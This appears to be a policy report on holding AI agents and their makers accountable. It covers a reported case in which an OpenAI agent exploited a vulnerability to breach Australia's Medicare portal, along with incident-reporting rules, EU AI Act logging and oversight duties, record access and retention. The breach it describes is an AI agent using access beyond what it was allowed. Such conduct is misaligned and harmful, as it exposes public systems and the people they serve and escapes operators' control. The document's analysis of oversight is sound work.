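OpenAI's records were good enough for a later review of billions of agent runs to reveal the breach. The company then spent four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In that time Australia's deputy prime minister travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports. An assistant minister later said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

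The government learned of the breach only because OpenAI decided to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that such reports were voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Services Australia could confirm the vulnerability itself, but it would need OpenAI's records to learn what led the agent to use it.

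Parliament did better at asking questions. An inquiry questioned OpenAI in October, and a senator's request led to the release of the correspondence, which also showed the government's own delays.

Consequences have been weakest. The federal police did not open a criminal investigation and said they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review it has not published in full. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models, but the legislation will not reach parliament until 2027.

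### Duties to report incidents

Australia's new rules may copy an existing requirement to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI documented the breach, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. Rules that set a reporting deadline should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents.

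Companies may also hold back information that could be used against them. A 2024 Australian cyber security bill addressed this by limiting how agencies may use what companies tell them about an incident, as Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains. The limits do not necessarily prevent a criminal investigation. The bill also gave larger businesses 72 hours to report ransom payments, and parliament passed it later that year.

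Organizations can miss deadlines even when the law sets them. Australia's federal auditor found that Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Several reporting laws already apply elsewhere. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a firm to report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This could cover the leaked email, but not the Medicare breach if no personal data was exposed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Its definition of such an incident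 centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover the Medicare breach either.

In the United States, six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 as part of voluntary commitments, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

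### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging and oversight, but they apply only to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment and credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A firm that builds a recruitment agent for its own use can be both.

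| Article | Who bears the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 12: record-keeping | Provider | Build the system to log automatically the events that matter for finding risks and monitoring its operation |
| 14: human oversight | Provider, with some measures for the deployer to carry out | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely |
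| 19: stored logs | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26: use | Deployer | Assign competent overseers with authority and support, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents |

The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26*, and on the texts of the other two articles as published by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal. Both retention periods can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and data protection law can change them. Deployers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell people when such a system helps make certain decisions about them.

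None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

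The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office powers over some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. They can appoint outside auditors and impose fines, and they must publish their decisions. This combination comes close to what Bovens requires of a forum. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through national regulators.

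### Where the Act fits agents badly

The Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act's rules depend on what a system is used for. A recruitment agent is high-risk, while a customer-service agent usually is not unless it contributes to something like a credit decision. The agent that leaked the email would therefore probably fall outside all four articles, although the GDPR would still apply.

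The log required for a high-risk agent may still leave out what an investigator needs. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and not for other uses such as recruitment. The biometric logs must identify the people who verified each result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet the article's purpose, because they miss transfers of authority, the steps people took to oversee the system and who was responsible for the final decision. That reading is reasonable, but regulators and courts have not settled the question.

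Each company is only required to keep the logs it controls. If a bank's agent passes a task to a supplier's agent, which uses a third company's tool, all three companies could comply and still no one might be able to reconstruct the whole task.

The six-month minimum may also be too short. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, but the logs might be gone by the time it opens a case. It can order a company to keep records, but that helps only if the records still exist.

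Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. It does not set a minimum catch rate, and people who know about the bias may still approve dangerous requests. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* suggests that a deployer should be able to show a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. Results from planted test cases would add evidence that the reviewer notices problems.

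An agent's behaviour may also change after release as it accumulates memory or gains tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. They also report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

### Who needs to see what

Access to a record is useful only to someone who can understand it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls government action *scrutable* if outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who was responsible. He treats this as a precondition for accountability, and warns that adding procedures and documents can make institutions harder to understand. For example, revising a single US air-quality limit took three years and produced a 200-page preamble. An agent's complete log could likewise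 be too long for a customer to make sense of.

| Person | What they need in the email case | Suitable access |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the agent did, and why a rule blocked its first draft | Full records of their own agents, with no ability to edit them |
| Affected customer | Which data leaked, who received it and who can put it right | A plain explanation and a redacted copy of the relevant records |
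| Internal auditor | Whether the firm followed its rules across departments | Any record, with a log of each one the auditor opens |
| Regulator | Whether the firm broke the law | Power to copy records, order their retention and question staff |
| Outside investigator | Whether the firm's account is true | Raw records within an agreed scope, including a sample the investigator chooses |
| Public | How often leaks happen and whether the firm fixes them | Counts, incident summaries and published decisions |

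An affected person's right to know can conflict with an employee's privacy. In a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer who had also worked there wanted to know who had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but generally not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. After the email leak, a firm could similarly tell the customer what happened and name someone who must respond, but give the operator's name only to the regulator.

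Outside investigators need enough independence to discover if the firm has given them incomplete records. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack discovered this despite the limits on their access.

### Redaction, queries and sealed records

*Redaction* removes details that a reader does not need. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Customer 17", lets the reader follow the same person through several records. The firm should keep the original under stricter access and record who removed what and why. The person under investigation should not decide what to remove. If the software hashes each field separately, the firm can withhold a name and still prove that it has not changed the rest.

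Removing names does not always hide identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries, having replaced users' names with numbers. Reporters soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, from her searches. The instructions operators give to agents can reveal just as much about who wrote them.

*Query-only access* lets an investigator ask questions of the records without reading them. The answers can be counts or summaries, as in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. But combining two answers can expose one person. Suppose one query shows that seven of 40 sales operators approved an email without opening it, and another shows that six of the 39 who joined before June did so. Anyone who knows who joined most recently can then work out that this person approved the email unopened. The firm can reduce this risk by limiting similar queries, adding a little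 random error to the counts and logging every question. Investigators also need a way to check some of the underlying records, because otherwise they have to trust the software that produces the answers.

*Sealed records* remain encrypted until someone has a good reason to open them, such as a complaint, a flag or a court order. The firm could let reviewers see the time, tool and result of each rule check, but require a privacy officer and a staff representative to unlock the text together. Random checks need their own exception because they examine records that nobody suspects. The firm could give those reviewers a redacted version.

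Sealing records also limits what outsiders can check. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to pursue welfare debts. The 2023 report of the inquiry into it had a sealed chapter of referrals for possible criminal and civil investigation, according to The Canberra Times' *The 57 recommendations to make sure robodebt never happens again*. Readers could not see from the report who had been referred. A firm that seals records should at least publish how many it opens and why, and how many requests it refuses.

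### The case against recording everything

Records of agents are also records of the people who use them. In the hypothetical firm, each operator's agents produce 2,500 records a day, or one every 11.5 seconds of an eight-hour shift. From these records, a manager could see when an operator paused, what they asked and how often they changed their mind. An Australian Senate committee heard that invasive AI monitoring at work posed a considerable risk to workers' rights and conditions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

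Research gives little reason to expect general monitoring to improve work. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples, Siegel, König and Lazar found almost no correlation between electronic monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitored workers reported slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10). A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues also found more stress and no evidence of better performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

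Monitoring aimed at a particular kind of misconduct can work better. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell by about 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. This supports using agent records to look for specific violations, but not to score everything an operator does. In the EU, an AI reviewer that evaluates operators' performance could count as high-risk, in which case the firm using it would have the duties above for its oversight system as well.

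A large archive also exposes personal data. If the firm kept every record for six months, it would hold about 900 million, many containing customer details copied from other systems. One intruder could then steal data that had previously been spread across departments.

Lawsuits can put records to uses their subjects never expected. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The general duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed searching that sample and providing only the relevant conversations, but a judge upheld the order for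 all 20 million in January 2026. The users were not parties to the case, and many had no reason to expect that lawyers would read their conversations.

People who know this may move sensitive conversations elsewhere. By late 2024, the SEC had fined more than 100 financial firms over $2 billion in total over unrecorded business messages, many sent by text or WhatsApp. The firms were legally required to keep these messages, but their staff still avoided the recorded channels. An operator who is unsure whether a task is legal might phone a colleague or use a private chatbot account, leaving the firm with a log that looks complete but omits the conversation.

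Being watched can also lead people to hide good ideas. When Ethan Bernstein put curtains around some production lines at a Chinese phone factory, their output rose by 10% to 15%. Workers had been hiding useful shortcuts from their managers. Operators may also hide better ways of using agents if every experiment becomes part of their performance record.

### Short retention, stored hashes and restricted access

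*Short retention* reduces what a thief can steal and what a court can demand. With a 30-day limit, the hypothetical firm would hold about 150 million records at a time instead of 900 million. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, so a 30-day limit might have destroyed the evidence. A firm could delete routine text after 90 days, keep the basic facts of each action for longer, and preserve everything related to a flag, complaint or irreversible action. For high-risk systems in the EU, it would generally have to keep records for at least six months.

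Deletion must follow a schedule set in advance. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, so it cannot start deleting records when a complaint arrives. A short retention period therefore keeps relevant records out of a lawsuit only if the company deleted them before it expected one.

If a firm stores a hash instead of the text, an investigator can later check that a copy is unchanged, but cannot recover the text from the hash. If the firm has deleted the leaked email and the recipient refuses to share their copy, the investigator cannot use the hash to find out what the agent disclosed.

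A hash may also fail to satisfy the GDPR's right to erasure, which lets people have their data deleted in some circumstances. Only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers are possible, and a good graphics card can compute more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so anyone with a bare hash of a phone number could recover the number in about a second by trying them all. European data protection authorities generally treat hashing as *pseudonymisation*, which hides a person's identity, but the result still counts as personal data.

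Adding a long random secret to the text before hashing makes guessing the text impractical for anyone without the secret. If the firm deletes both the text and the secret, the remaining hash reveals almost nothing. France's data protection authority, CNIL, said in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that such methods come close to erasure in effect, but it left open whether they fully satisfy the law. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the person.

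A firm should therefore never put a bare hash of personal data in a permanent log. It can build its tamper-evident chain from hashes protected by a secret and store the text separately, so that deleting the text does not break the chain. Names, times and addresses elsewhere in the record may still identify the person, so the firm must delete them too or have a legal reason to keep them. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for records that EU or national law requires a firm to keep and records needed for legal claims.

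*Role-based access* gives people permissions according to their jobs. It prevents the sales team from browsing the legal department's records, but a reviewer whose role covers the whole firm can still look up a colleague out of curiosity. Software should require a case number before it opens a record, save the reader's name and let someone outside the review team check for unexplained searches. The firm should also bar managers from using the records for routine performance reviews. A court could still order disclosure, so the firm should not promise staff that nobody else will ever read the records.

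### What a finding should set in motion

A firm needs to decide what follows a finding before it knows who is responsible. For the leaked email, its procedure could be:

1. The person who discovers the leak pauses the agent's ability to send email.
2. The agent's owner preserves the relevant records and informs the privacy officer the same day.
3. The privacy officer decides whether the leak must be reported and, where the GDPR applies, notifies the authority within 72 hours.
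4. The firm tells the affected customer what leaked and names someone with the authority to order a remedy.
5. Someone from another department checks within a month that the repair works.

Each step needs a named person, as in any escalation route. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in an inbox for a day and a half because neither side had made sure a particular person would read it.

Anyone the firm blames should be able to see the records used against them, add missing context, and appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The firm could also promise not to punish people who promptly report their own honest mistakes, but still penalize deliberate violations and cover-ups. If the operator in the email case had noticed the wrong recipient a minute after approving the message, that promise might have led them to report it before the customer complained.
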